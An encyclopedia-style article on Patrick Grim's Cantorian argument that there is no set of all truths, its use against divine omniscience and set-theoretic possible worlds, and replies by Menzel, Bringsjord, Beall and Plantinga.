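# Grim's Cantorian Argument That There Is No Set of All Truths

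## The argument of 1984 and its use against omniscience

In 1984 Patrick Grim, a philosopher at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, published "There Is No Set of All Truths", a three-page note in the journal *Analysis*. A truth here is a true proposition, and a proposition is what a sentence says, which can be true or false and which someone can believe or know. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had proved that every set has more subsets than members. Grim applied this theorem to sets of truths and argued that any such set gives rise to more truths than it contains, so no set contains all truths.

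The result interested philosophers of religion because, on the traditional view, God knows every truth, and Grim went on to argue that nothing could. It also mattered to metaphysics, where some accounts treated a possible world as a set of propositions. The claims that there is no set of all truths, that one cannot speak of all truths, and that there can be no omniscient being are distinct, and a philosopher can hold some without the others. In an exchange of letters with Grim, published as Plantinga and Grim (1993), *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, Alvin Plantinga was inclined to agree that there is no set of all truths, but he still spoke of all truths and saw no difficulty in a God who knows them.

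### Cantor's theorem

A set is a collection taken as a single object, and sets with the same members are the same set. A set A is a subset of a set B when every member of A is also a member of B. So every set is a subset of itself, and the empty set, which has no members, is a subset of every set. The power set of B is the set of all subsets of B. For example, if a, b and c are three truths, the set {a, b, c} has eight subsets: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}.

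Finite sets can be compared by counting their members. Mathematicians compare infinite sets using one-to-one mappings, which never give two different things the same partner. If there is a one-to-one mapping from A into B, then B has at least as many members as A. If there is also no one-to-one mapping from B into A, then B has more. By this method there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because doubling pairs off the whole numbers with the even numbers. Cantor proved, however, that some infinite sets are larger than others.

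Every set has at least as many subsets as members, since one can pair each member x with the subset {x}. To show that it has more, one must rule out a one-to-one mapping from the subsets into the members. If there were such a mapping, one could reverse it and send any unused members to the empty set, which would give an assignment of subsets to members that reached every subset. So it is enough to show that no assignment reaches every subset.

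Let f assign to each member x of a set S some subset f(x) of S. Each x either belongs to f(x) or does not. Collect the ones that do not:

D = {x ∈ S : x ∉ f(x)}

Let f assign a subset of S to each member of S, and let the diagonal set D contain exactly those members x of S that do not belong to f(x). Suppose f assigned D to some member d, so that f(d) = D. If d belongs to D, then d does not belong to f(d), which is D. If d does not belong to D, then d meets the condition for belonging to D. Both cases are contradictory, so f does not assign D to any member of S. Since f was arbitrary, every such assignment misses some subset of S.

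Suppose a mapping sends the three truths a, b and c to {a, b}, {c} and {a, c}, respectively. Both a and c belong to their assigned sets, but b does not, so the diagonal is {b}. The mapping sends nothing to {b}. Sending b to {b} instead doesn't fix this, because all three truths then belong to their assigned sets and the diagonal becomes the empty set, which the new mapping misses.

### From subsets to truths

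Grim restated the argument several times. The version in Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, with one tacit premise written out, goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a set T of all truths.
2. Choose any truth t. For each subset A of T, either t is a member of A or it is not, and whichever is the case, there is a truth to that effect.
3. Different subsets of T give different truths.
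4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
5. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
6. So there are more truths than members of T. T leaves some truth out, contrary to the supposition.

In the small example, suppose the truth t is a. It is true that a is a member of {a, b}, true that a is not a member of {b, c}, and so on for all eight subsets. This gives eight truths, but a set with three members can contain at most three of them.

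The argument does not depend on the choice of t, and Grim remarks that there are "myriad other ways" to find a truth for each subset. But it requires the premise that these truths are all distinct. If two subsets could share a truth, there might be fewer truths than subsets, and the comparison of sizes would fail. The 1988 text refers only to a truth "corresponding" to each subset. Grim wrote explicitly of a distinct truth for each in a later reply to a critic, *On Omniscience and a 'Set of All Truths'*. The premise is natural if one thinks of propositions as having parts, since a proposition about {a, b} and a proposition about {b, c} are then about different things. Still, it is a substantive assumption about propositions that no axiom of set theory supplies, and Beall answered Grim by denying it in *A Neglected Response to the Grim Result*.

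### A version without counting, and Russell's Appendix B

Readers who distrust comparisons between infinite sizes can do without them. Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, give a direct version, which they take from the philosopher Christopher Menzel. Suppose again that T is the set of all truths. For each subset P of T, let p(P) be the proposition that every member of P is true. Since P contains only truths, p(P) is itself a truth, and so a member of T. Some of these propositions may belong to the very subset they are about. Let R be the set of those that do not:

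R = {x ∈ T : for some P ⊆ T, x = p(P) and x ∉ P}

R is a subset of T, so there is a truth p(R). Suppose p(R) is not in R. Then it is a truth about a subset to which it does not belong, so it meets the condition for being in R, which contradicts the supposition. Hence p(R) is in R. It must then meet R's condition, so for some subset P, p(R) = p(P) and p(R) does not belong to P. Different subsets have different truths, so P is R, and p(R) does not belong to R. This is a contradiction, so T does not exist.

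The proof needs only three assumptions. The first is that each subset P of T has a truth p(P). The second is distinctness, which justifies the step from p(R) = p(P) to R = P. The third is Separation, which is needed to form R from T. This axiom says that, given a set and a condition, there is a set of exactly those members that meet the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* explains that set theorists often adopt this more cautious axiom in place of the unrestricted rule that every condition determines a set. The proof doesn't form a power set or compare the sizes of sets.

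The argument also identifies a missing truth. The same reasoning shows that p(R) lies outside any set of truths, without assuming that the set is complete. For example, if none of the truths in {a, b, c} has the form "every member of P is true", then R is empty, and the missing truth is that every member of the empty set is true, which holds trivially because the empty set has no members. If that truth is added to the set, it becomes the only member of R, and the enlarged set lacks the truth that every member of this new R is true. This process can be repeated indefinitely.

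Bertrand Russell found essentially this construction eighty years before Grim and published it in Appendix B of *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* dates the discovery to 1902, a year after Russell discovered his paradox about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Russell noticed that each class m of propositions seems to have its own proposition, namely that every member of m is true. Propositions would then be as numerous as classes of propositions, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. The contradiction can be derived from the class w of all such propositions that are not members of their own m. Russell's remedy for the earlier paradox, the simple theory of types, sorts things into levels and forbids classes that mix levels, but it does not help here because it places all propositions on one level.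 Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege about the problem in September 1902, and Frege blamed the notation. In 1958 John Myhill rediscovered the paradox in a logical system of Alonzo Church's.

Grim and Russell differ mainly in what they took the contradiction to refute. Russell derived his in a logic that accepted a class for every property, so he had to find an assumption to give up. Grim could start from later set theory, which already does without a set of all sets, and treat the contradiction as an ordinary disproof of the supposition that T exists.

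### Other totalities, and possible worlds

The same reasoning applies to more than truths. Grim (1986), in *On Sets and Worlds*, adds that there is no set of all propositions, of all falsehoods, or of all necessary truths. A set of all propositions would give a set of all truths by Separation. The argument covers falsehoods if one replaces each truth about a subset with its negation. It covers necessary truths unchanged, because the 1984 note had already paired each subset with a necessary truth. Conjoining each of these with a chosen contingent truth shows that there is no set of all contingent truths either. Replacing propositions with facts or states of affairs does not avoid the problem, since there is a fact about each set of facts just as there is a truth about each set of truths.

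Grim stated in 1988 that the argument works against a set of all truths of a given type whenever truths about which of them belong to which sets are also of that type. Whether there is a set of all metamathematical truths, for instance, depends on whether truths about which metamathematical truths belong to which sets are themselves metamathematical. The argument does not rule out a set of all the truths printed in a particular encyclopedia, because most truths about sets of those truths are not printed there.

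In the 1984 note, Grim reports, he applied the argument only to possible worlds. Philosophers use possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, to explain possibility and necessity. A proposition is necessary, for example, if it is true in every possible world. On one account, a world is a maximal consistent set of propositions, meaning that its members could all be true together and that adding any other proposition would make it inconsistent. The actual world would then be the set of all truths, but there is no such set. The account also fails for merely possible worlds. Adding a necessary truth to a consistent set cannot make it inconsistent, so a maximal set would have to contain a different necessary truth about each of its subsets, which is impossible because every set has more subsets than members.

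Selmer Bringsjord published a similar argument in 1985. According to Grim's *Worlds by supervenience* (1997), Allen Hazen later conceded the point and proposed a different construction of worlds. *Worlds and Propositions Set Free* (Bueno, Menzel and Zalta 2014) traces a Russell-style paradox about worlds to the use of set theory in defining them. The argument therefore damages only the definition of worlds as sets of propositions. Plantinga's definition mentions no such sets. He had defined a world as a possible state of affairs that, for every state of affairs, either includes it or precludes it. In 1986 Grim thought it unclear whether this helped, because "every" here ranges over all states of affairs, no set contains them all, and the only worked-out semantics for such words used sets.

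### What an omniscient being would know

Omniscience is knowing every truth and believing no falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, many philosophers define it simply as knowing every truth, reasoning that a being who knew all truths could hardly also believe that one of them was false.

In the 1988 paper, Grim first approached omniscience through Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system of a standard kind that is strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth. A knower whose knowledge had the structure of such a system could not know everything. But God need not be such a knower, and Grim allowed that theologians might even welcome the result as a precise statement of what God is not. The Cantorian argument needs no analogy between minds and formal systems. Its premises are that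 an omniscient being's knowledge would constitute a set of all truths and that there is no such set. It follows that there is no omniscient being.

That inference adds to the argument of 1984 the premise that the things an omniscient being knows form a set. Without this premise, the absence of a set of all truths implies nothing about what anyone can know. Plantinga later questioned the premise.

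Two variants, which Grim credits to correspondents, help show how much the argument depends on the premise. J. H. Sobel dropped the assumption that the being knows everything. He assumed only that it knows itself very well, so that whenever a set contains only propositions it knows, it knows this about the set. If the propositions it knows form a set, that set has more subsets than members, and the being knows a different truth about each subset. It would then know more propositions than the set of everything it knows contains, which is a contradiction. The contradiction therefore doesn't require omniscience, but it still requires a set of things known. David Boyer tried to avoid sets of truths by imagining God, an archangel who knows nothing, and a host of other archangels, no two of whom know exactly the same things and each of whom knows only part of what God knows. God knows a truth about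 each of these beings, such as whether such a being is possible. By Cantor's reasoning there are more archangels than things God knows. However, the archangels stand in for subsets, and the proof works only if there is one for every combination of things God knows.

Grim offered all this as "a suggestion" rather than a proof. He concluded that omniscience is impossible "within any logic we have". He argued that the logic we have deals in systems and sets, and that neither yields a coherent notion of omniscience. A theist may hope for some future logic that collects all truths in another way. Grim called that hope a promissory note and pointed out that a defender of circular squares could make the same appeal. The comparison is a little harsh, because a circular square is contradictory by the meanings of the words, whereas "knows every truth" becomes contradictory only when one adds the claim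 about sets.

Grim also used the result against a remark by Plantinga. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo had mocked his ontological argument by using its pattern to prove the existence of a greatest possible island. Plantinga answered that the idea of a greatest island is incoherent because an island could always have more palm trees, whereas knowledge has an intrinsic maximum. Grim replied that knowledge has no maximum, because every body of knowledge leaves out some truth, just as every natural number has a greater one. Here too, Cantor's theorem guarantees a missing truth only if the body of knowledge forms a set.

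Grim also drew a broader metaphysical conclusion, that the universe is "essentially open and incomplete". Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* opens by describing the world as the totality of facts, and Grim thought this must be "dead wrong". He noted one scholar's objection that facts in Wittgenstein's technical sense do not include truths about set membership.

Grim's book *The Incomplete Universe* (1991) presents another argument against omniscience alongside the Cantorian one. Lampert and Waldrop cite it, along with Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, for using the Knower, a paradox due to David Kaplan and Richard Montague, against omniscience. In a simplified version, let k be the sentence "God does not know that k is true". If God knew k, then k would be true, and God would not know it. So God does not know k, and k is therefore true. Since we have now proved k, a God who knows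 whatever can be proved does know k, which is a contradiction. The paradox arises from self-reference and involves no set of things known, so a theist who answers the Cantorian argument by denying that God's knowledge forms a set must still answer the Knower.

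## Other set theories, a lesser omniscience and fewer truths, 1986 to 2000

Grim's early critics tried to keep the set of all truths by changing the set theory. The first proposal came in 1986, when Menzel, in *On Set Theoretic Possible Worlds*, answered Bringsjord's argument that possible worlds cannot be sets of propositions. Menzel concluded that they can be, but only if one abandons the axiom that every set has a power set. If worlds are sets of propositions, the actual world is the set of all truths, so the proposal also applied to Grim's argument.

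### Sets without power sets

Menzel first considered whether such a large collection would have to be a proper class, a collection that is not a set and cannot be a member of anything. Set theorists often picture sets as forming in stages. Objects that are not sets have rank 0, a set of such objects has rank 1, and every other set comes at the first stage after all its members. On Menzel's view, as Grim reports it, a collection fails to be a set when its members occur at arbitrarily high ranks, as they do in the collection of all sets, because no stage then comes after them all. But propositions are not sets and have no members, so they all have rank 0, and a set of them has rank 1 however many there are.

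Grim thought this view of rank might be too narrow, because propositions may need ranks of their own. A set of propositions is self-mentioning if one of its members mentions the set itself. Let S be the set of all propositions that mention only sets that are not self-mentioning. If S is self-mentioning, one of its members mentions S, but members of S mention only sets that are not self-mentioning. If S is not self-mentioning, the proposition that S is a set belongs to S and mentions it, so S is self-mentioning. One way to avoid this contradiction is to rank a set of propositions above every set that its members mention. A set of all propositions would then have no fixed rank, and Menzel would lose his reason for admitting it.

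Menzel also needed to change more than the power set axiom. Under standard set theory's axiom of Replacement, exchanging each member of a set for some object yields another set. For each ordinal number (the ordinals index the stages), there is a truth that it is an ordinal. If all truths formed a set, one could exchange these truths for their ordinals and obtain a set of all ordinals, which is impossible. Menzel's *Modal Realism and the Absolute Infinite* makes the general point that Replacement admits only sets whose size does not outpace their height in the hierarchy. The 1986 proposal allowed for this by "adjusting" the remaining axioms to admit large sets.

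Grim had two replies. He objected first to the cost. Without power sets, much of Cantor's theory of the infinite is lost, and one must add the set of real numbers and other large sets by special axioms. Menzel had presented the weaker theory as suited to someone with austere, constructivist views about sets, and Grim found nothing austere in adding sets by decree. He then argued that the sacrifice would not even work. Suppose T is the set of all truths. By Separation, T has a subset C that contains just the truths about sets of truths. Let f be any one-to-one mapping from T into C, write a(f(x)) for the set that f(x) is about, and form the diagonal:

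c′ = {x ∈ T : x ∉ a(f(x))}

C contains a truth about c′. But f cannot map any member d of T to that truth, because d would then belong to c′ if and only if it did not. Grim concluded that C is larger than T, although C is a subset of T.

This proof has a gap. If C were smaller than T, no one-to-one mapping from T into C would exist, and the claim that every such mapping misses some member of C would be trivially true. To get a contradiction, one must also show that T maps one-to-one into C, for instance by pairing each truth t with the truth that {t} has one member. One then needs the theorem that two sets have the same size if each maps one-to-one into the other.

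Menzel returned to the dispute in "Sets and Worlds Again" (2012). According to Badía's *Mundos posibles y paradojas* (2013), Menzel objected that Grim's proof either tacitly uses the power set axiom or needs much more set theory than the debate had involved. In his article, however, Menzel also admitted that his own proposal had been mistaken, and he derived the contradiction from Separation alone by reviving Russell's construction (the direct version given earlier). Grim's proof can be repaired in a similar way. The repair collects the members of C that do not belong to the set they are about, and a truth about this collection then belongs to it exactly if it does not.

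Menzel's proof concerns the actual world, but he noted that it extends to other worlds if one chooses a necessary truth about each subset. Badía extends it without using necessity. For each subset S of a world, the world contains either a certain proposition about S or its negation. Some of the propositions and negations chosen this way are not in the subset they concern, and the set of these leads to the same contradiction, given that the ones chosen for different subsets are distinct.

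So Grim was right that giving up power sets is not enough, even if his first proof was incomplete. Anyone who wants a set of all truths, and accepts a distinct truth about each of its subsets, has to restrict Separation. Grim had mentioned that option in 1986, along with the option of using a language that cannot speak of truths about sets of truths. He thought such a language unsatisfactory, since there clearly are such truths.

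### Proper classes and New Foundations

Even if the truths do not form a set, they might form a proper class. Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory (VNBG) has both sets and proper classes, and any condition that quantifies only over sets determines a class. One can try to repeat Russell's construction there with a class T of all truths. Let R be the class of truths in T that are about some set of truths and do not belong to that set. The argument shows only that R is not a set. To get a contradiction, R would have to cover truths about classes as well as sets. Its membership condition would then quantify over classes, and VNBG does not guarantee that such a condition determines a class.

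The same restriction weakens mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 meets a condition, and n + 1 meets it whenever n does, then every natural number meets it. VNBG cannot prove induction for every condition its language can express. Grim called this too great a loss in his 1988 paper. Quine had suggested a modified version of VNBG that recovers induction by letting more conditions determine classes, but Grim pointed out that this also revives the Cantorian argument against a class of all truths.

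Grim's other, non-technical objection is that a proper class cannot be a member of anything, but a class of all truths seems to belong to many further classes. For example, it should form a pair with the class of all falsehoods, and if God knows every truth, it should belong to the class of classes of things known by existing beings. Quine had complained about proper classes in general that "we want to be able to form finite classes, in all ways". The objection is most serious for possible worlds, because philosophers often speak of the class of worlds in which something happens, and worlds could not belong to that class if they were proper classes. Someone who only wants to collect the truths might be willing to do without classes of such collections.

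Quine's own theory, New Foundations (1937), avoids this objection because it has a set of everything, which is a member of itself. Quine blocked the paradoxes by restricting the conditions that determine sets. It must be possible to number the variables in a condition so that wherever "x ∈ y" appears, the number of y is one higher than that of x, and wherever "x = y" appears, the two numbers are equal. The condition "x is not a member of x" fails this test, so there need be no set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Cantor's condition x ∉ f(x) fails too, because membership requires f(x) to have a higher number than x, while a mapping in New Foundations pairs things with the same number. Without the diagonal set, Cantor's theorem does not hold in general. Everything in New Foundations is a set, so every member of the universal set is also a subset of it, and the universal set is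 its own power set.

This protects a set of all truths only if a truth and the set it is about must have the same number. In that case, the condition for Russell's R fails the test, and R need not exist. If the truth may have a number one lower than the set, the condition passes and the contradiction returns. New Foundations by itself has no rule for propositions, so a defender of the set of all truths would have to justify requiring the same number.

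Grim's main complaint about New Foundations again concerned induction, which one cannot prove in general for conditions that fail the numbering test. Quine himself called the omission "needless and arbitrary". Grim added that in 1953 Ernst Specker had disproved the axiom of choice within New Foundations. Most mathematicians accept this axiom, by which any set of nonempty sets that do not overlap has a corresponding set with exactly one member from each.

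NFU, a variant of New Foundations that allows objects that are not sets, avoids Specker's result. Ronald Jensen introduced NFU and proved that it is consistent on modest assumptions and remains so with the axiom of choice added. It also suits propositions better, since they are not sets. With choice, the objects that are not sets outnumber the sets, which leaves room for a distinct truth about every set of truths. In *Overview of Randall Holmes's Home Page*, Holmes mentions a published elementary set theory textbook that uses NFU, so one can develop ordinary mathematics in that theory.

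When Grim was writing, nobody knew whether New Foundations was consistent. It is now known to be consistent: Holmes announced a proof in 2010, and Sky Wilshaw, then a student at Cambridge, later formally verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof covers only pure set theory, not a theory that adds propositions and truths about sets of propositions, and it does not restore the missing cases of induction. Still, a set of all truths in a theory of this kind is a more serious option than it seemed in 1988, though it requires a principled account of how propositions fit the numbering rule.

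### Knowing everything one can know

In 1989 Bringsjord endorsed the proposal to drop the power set axiom and offered a separate defence of omniscience. He suggested that there may be truths God cannot know, such as what it is like to be ignorant or finite. He therefore proposed that a being is omniscient if it knows every proposition it can know. This definition follows a familiar treatment of omnipotence, on which God is omnipotent because he can do everything that a being of his kind can do.

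Grim replied in 1990 that it is odd to defend omniscience by saying there are truths God does not know. He also argued that Bringsjord's change does not avoid the Cantorian problem. If the truths that Bringsjord's God knows form a set, then by the argument of 1984 this set leaves out some truth about set membership. But knowing such a truth does not require being ignorant or finite, so Bringsjord's God should know it.

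Bringsjord's definition also has a defect unrelated to sets. A being that by its very nature can know only that it is conscious, and does know this, would be omniscient by the definition, because it knows everything it can know. If tomato juice is by nature incapable of consciousness, it would be omniscient too, because there is no proposition it could know. Grim noted that the same is true of boulders and the Pacific Ocean. These cases refute the definition as Bringsjord wrote it, but not a version that first specifies a wide range of truths and then requires an omniscient being to know all of them.

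Lampert and Waldrop consider several views of this second kind, which they call restricted omniscience. On a view associated with William Hasker and Richard Swinburne, God knows every truth that God can know, but these may not include some truths about what people will freely do. Other views exclude from God's knowledge truths that only one person can grasp, such as the one Norman Kretzmann would express by saying "I am Norman Kretzmann", or truths that depend on the current time. Since all these views deny that God knows every truth, the absence of a set of all truths does not count against them directly.

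Lampert and Waldrop therefore apply the argument to true self-identities, trivial truths such as 2 = 2 that God should know on any of these views. Suppose there is a set of all true self-identities. Each of its subsets P has its own self-identity, the truth that P = P, so Russell's construction leads to a contradiction as before. Hence there is no such set. There is also no set of all truths that God can know, because Separation would then yield the set of all true self-identities.

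Grim's argument therefore gives a theist no reason to prefer restricted omniscience. Lampert and Waldrop trace the problem to the assumption that God is a perfect logical reasoner, not to how much God knows. They say that restricted omniscience is false only insofar as it entails that there is a set of all truths God knows. A theist who rejects that entailment can keep either restricted omniscience or the traditional view.

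Lampert and Waldrop extend the argument from self-reference in the same way. Let b be the sentence "If God believes that b is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose God believes that b is true. God believes nothing false, so b is true, and therefore 0 = 1. Deriving 0 = 1 from this supposition proves b. If God believes whatever logic can prove, God believes that b is true, and so 0 = 1. This argument does not assume that God knows every truth, or that every proposition is true or false. It therefore also applies to open theists who hold that some propositions about the future are neither. Since it involves no set of things known, denying that there is such a set does not answer it.

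### Only one necessary truth

The argument about self-identities requires the truth that P = P to differ from the truth that Q = Q whenever P and Q are different sets. In 2000 Beall challenged Grim with a well-known theory of propositions on which they are the same truth. According to this theory, which Robert Stalnaker has defended, a proposition is a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world. Propositions are then coarse-grained, meaning that they cannot differ if they are true in the same worlds. Only one function assigns "true" to every world, so there is only one necessary truth.

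A set could not have had different members, so if t belongs to a set A, it necessarily belongs to A, and if it does not, it necessarily does not. On this theory, then, all the truths that Grim assigned to the subsets of T are the same truth. Beall grants that there is a truth for every subset but says that Grim "miscounted" in concluding that there are as many truths as subsets.

Grim had also given a version with contingent truths. He chose a contingent truth c and, for each subset S of T, took whichever of the conjunctions "c, and c is in S" and "c, and c is not in S" is true. These conjunctions are contingent because c is. But the second part of each is true in every world, so each conjunction is true in exactly the worlds where c is true and, on the coarse-grained theory, is the same truth as c.

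An example with three worlds makes the counting clear. Let the worlds be 1, 2 and 3, with world 1 actual, and represent each proposition by the worlds in which it is true. There are two choices for each world, so there are eight propositions. Four of them are true in world 1:

- k, true only in world 1
- c, true in worlds 1 and 2
- d, true in worlds 1 and 3
- n, true in all three worlds

The set T of all truths is {k, c, d, n}, which has sixteen subsets. For every subset, the truth about whether c belongs to it holds in all three worlds, so that truth is n. Conjoining this truth with c gives c in every case. Cantor's theorem still holds, since T has sixteen subsets and only four members, but it does not produce a truth outside T.

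The direct version fails in the same way. For each subset P of T, the proposition that every member of P is true holds in just the worlds where all members of P are true. For {c, d} that is only world 1, so the proposition is k, which is not in {c, d}. For the empty set it is n, which is not in the empty set. The propositions c and d arise only from subsets that contain them, so Russell's set R is {k, n}. The proposition that every member of R is true is also k, which is in R. There is no contradiction, because k qualifies for R through {c, d} rather than through R itself. The original proof ruled this out by assuming that different subsets have different truths.

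The theory blocks the proof and, if the possible worlds form a set, also provides a set of all truths. The functions from worlds to truth values then form a set too, and Separation yields the set of those that are true in the actual world. Lampert and Waldrop also favour a solution of this general kind, and say that their answer to the argument from self-reference converges with Beall's.

Beall acknowledges that the theory faces serious difficulties. If there is only one necessary truth, then the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 is the same as Fermat's Last Theorem, and anyone who believes the first believes the second. More generally, people would believe every logical consequence of what they believe. Stalnaker and others have tried to explain why this seems false. Beall leaves the defence of the theory to another occasion, but counts its answer to Grim as a further reason to take it seriously.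 The consequence is especially awkward for an account of omniscience, because a child who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would know every mathematical truth, and God would know no more mathematics than the child.

The theory is also incompatible with the account of worlds that Bringsjord and Grim attacked. As Badía explains, Robert Adams took propositions as basic and built worlds from them, whereas David Lewis took worlds to be concrete universes and identified propositions with sets of them. Someone who adopts Beall's reply has to follow Lewis at least in explaining propositions in terms of worlds, and so needs an account of worlds that does not define them by propositions.

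It is also not obvious that the worlds form a set. If they do not, standard set theory has no function that assigns a value to every world, so even the one necessary truth does not exist as such a function. Nolan (2023) notes that Lewis was committed to a set of worlds. But in Menzel's summary, Lewis also held that for any cardinal number and any world, there could be that many duplicates of the objects in that world. Without some limit, this gives worlds of every size, which by Replacement are too many to form a set. Lewis limited the number of duplicates by requiring them to fit into a possible space-time.

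Grim found another argument against a set of worlds in a book by Martin Davies. David Kaplan's version supposes that any proposition could be the only one that anyone is thinking at a given moment. Each proposition would then have its own world, so there would be at least as many worlds as propositions. But if every set of worlds gives a proposition, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more propositions than worlds. Bueno and colleagues reject Kaplan's supposition as a logical falsehood. It is false in the example above, where there are eight propositions but only three worlds. A defender of Beall's reply has to say that it is also false of the real worlds, and accept that there are propositions that nobody could single out in this way.

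## The exchange between Plantinga and Grim, 1993

In the first of the eleven letters that make up Plantinga and Grim, Plantinga grants that there is probably no set of all truths, unlike Menzel before him and Beall after him, who tried to save it. He asks why a being that knows every truth should need such a set. There is probably no set of all propositions either, yet every proposition is either true or not true. He argues that if we can say this without a set of all propositions, we can also say that God knows every true proposition.

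### Whether "all" requires a set

Grim thought this the most plausible reply to his argument. He answered that the only semantics we have for words like "all" uses sets. A semantics is an account of when sentences are true. On the standard account, "everything" ranges over a set, called the domain of quantification, and "Everything is F" is true when every member of that set is F. For "every proposition" to range over all propositions, there would have to be a set of all propositions, which the Cantorian argument rules out. Grim allowed that someone might devise a semantics without sets, or do without formal semantics, as George Boolos had done for some plural expressions. But he thought the defender of omniscience had to produce the new semantics, and he accepted that until then logical laws about every proposition faced the same problem as omniscience.

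Plantinga replied that the standard semantics cannot explain what "every" means, because its own account of the word refers to every member of the domain. He also thought it gave the wrong results. It treats "All dogs are good-natured" as equivalent to a long conjunction of claims, one for each actual dog, that the dog is good-natured. If there had been a few extra, evil-tempered dogs, the sentence would have been false but the conjunction would still have been true. If he had to choose, Plantinga would give up this semantics rather than the claim that every proposition is true or not true.

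The example of the dogs is the weaker point. Grim suspected that familiar approaches to possible worlds could deal with it, and a semantics that gives each world its own domain does. The circularity is harder to answer. We must understand "every" before we can understand the semantics, which undermines Grim's reason for denying that "all" can range over things that form no set, though it doesn't prove that "all" can do so. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, adds that a set is determined by its members, so one has to be able to speak of the members first. He also objects that if "all" always needs a set and there is no set of everything, then "Nothing exists" is not even false, and "All existing things exist" is not true.

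### Properties in place of sets

Grim also argued that giving up sets would not be enough. Plantinga had suggested that speaking of all truths might require a property that all truths have and nothing else has. Grim constructed a Cantorian argument against that too:

1. Take any property T that supposedly belongs to all truths and to nothing else. Call the things that have it t's.
2. Consider the properties that apply to at least one t, together with one property that applies to nothing.
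3. Suppose a one-to-one mapping g pairs the t's with these properties and reaches every one of them. Let D be the property of being a t to which g(t) does not apply. If g paired some t with D, then D would apply to that t if and only if it did not. So g misses D, and there are more such properties than t's.
4. For each of these properties there is a distinct truth, such as the truth that it is a property.
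5. So there are more truths than t's, and T does not belong to all truths.

Plantinga objected that mappings and comparisons of size are notions from set theory. Grim replied by defining them in terms of relations. A relation R maps the things with property P₁ one-to-one into the things with property P₂ when each P₁ thing bears R to exactly one P₂ thing, and no two P₁ things bear R to the same one. It maps them one-to-one onto the P₂ things if, in addition, every P₂ thing has some P₁ thing that bears R to it. There are more P₂ things than P₁ things when some relation maps the P₁ things one-to-one into the P₂ things but none maps them one-to-one onto the P₂ things. Plantinga accepted these definitions.

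He then restated the argument for properties in general and picked out the premise that supplies the diagonal:

(a) For any properties A and B, and any mapping f from the things that have A onto the things that have B, there is a property C that a thing x has if and only if x has A and x does not have f(x).

Plantinga tested (a) on a property that everything has, such as not being a married bachelor. Let A and B both be this property, and let f be the identity mapping, which sends each thing to itself. Then f(x) is x, so C is the property of not exemplifying oneself. The property of being a dog would have C, because it is not a dog, but the property of being a property would not, because it is a property. C itself would have C if and only if it did not, which is Russell's paradox stated for properties instead of classes. So if there is a property that everything has, (a) is false.

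Someone who finds (a) compelling can draw the opposite conclusion, that no property belongs to everything, just as there is no set of all sets in standard set theory. The example therefore does not settle whether to reject (a). Plantinga found it easier to give up (a) than to stop speaking of all propositions and properties. He also asked how anyone could understand (a) without speaking of all properties, since it begins "For any properties".

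### Which premise to give up

Grim thought that (a) looked doubtful only because Plantinga had stated it so technically. Suppose a mapping pairs the truths someone knows with all truths. Some of the known truths will each be paired with a truth about itself, and the others will not. Surely, Grim said, there is a truth about those others, for instance that they are all truths.

He also derived (a) from a simpler principle, the counterpart of Separation for properties, which lets us narrow any property with any condition we can express. Narrowing A with the condition "does not have f(x)" yields C. Grim expected that any restriction on the principle that avoided paradox would also rule out a property of all properties, just as avoiding paradox in set theory had ruled out the set of all sets. He remarked that set theorists would welcome a restriction that did not, because they could derive from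 it a theory with a set of all sets. But Quine's New Foundations was already such a theory, so such a restriction was clearly possible, whatever Grim's other objections to New Foundations.

Grim next objected that the diagonal argument can be restated without properties. Even if D is not a property, it is still something, such as a condition or a specification. One can then count conditions instead of properties, find a distinct truth about each condition, and conclude as before that there are more truths than t's. Plantinga never answered this directly. However, conditions have a paradox of their own, since the condition of not satisfying oneself would satisfy itself if and only if it did not. Anyone who speaks of all conditions must therefore deny that this description gives a condition, and Plantinga could likewise deny that Grim's new diagonal description gives one. He would still have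 to explain what it does give.

Plantinga did not want to reject all diagonals, since Cantor's theorem and Gödel's theorem depend on them. Grim doubted that anyone could say in general which ones to reject, and he suspected that any proposed rule would face a counterexample constructed in its own terms. Without a rule, he said, rejecting diagonals one by one is unprincipled.

Plantinga answered that he did have a principle: when several propositions together lead to a contradiction by impeccable steps, one should give up those with "the least intuitive support". He admitted that the diagonals seem to exist and that rejecting them has a drawback, but he thought any way out of a real paradox has one. He also didn't expect a general procedure for telling in advance which assumptions will cause trouble. Grim replied that relying on intuition case by case is neither universal nor a principle.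 Grim's description of the method is fair, but it doesn't show that Plantinga's particular choice is wrong.

They also disagreed about which claims to weigh against each other. Grim weighed omniscience against some basic principles about truth and knowledge, rather than against an awkward diagonal. The principles were these: the diagonal things are simply some of the things we started with; if there are such things, there must be a truth about them; and an omniscient being must know that truth. Plantinga weighed the diagonal against what he considered the obvious truth that every proposition is true or not true, rather than against omniscience.

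Grim's argument needs a truth about exactly the diagonal things, so his claim that there must be a truth about them is less secure than it sounds. Plantinga has no reason to deny that there are truths about everything, but these are about other things as well as the diagonal ones. He made a related point about another of Grim's arguments, which attacks universal propositions, meaning propositions about all propositions. That argument starts by supposing that P is a universal proposition. Then some one-to-one mapping f pairs the propositions P is about with all propositions. Let q be a proposition about exactly those propositions p for which f(p) is not about p. For some r, f(r) is q, and then q is about r if and only if q is not about r.

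Plantinga doubted that q exists. It would presumably begin "For every proposition p, if f(p) is not about p, then ...", and such a proposition seems to be about every proposition, not only those that meet the condition. Grim answered that by this reasoning every proposition would be about the whole universe, as Russell once held. He also said that the argument could do without "about" by using a property that all and only those propositions share, or the truth that precisely those propositions are propositions. Plantinga was willing to consider such variants one at a time. Each needs its own diagonal, so he could ask in each case whether that diagonal exists.

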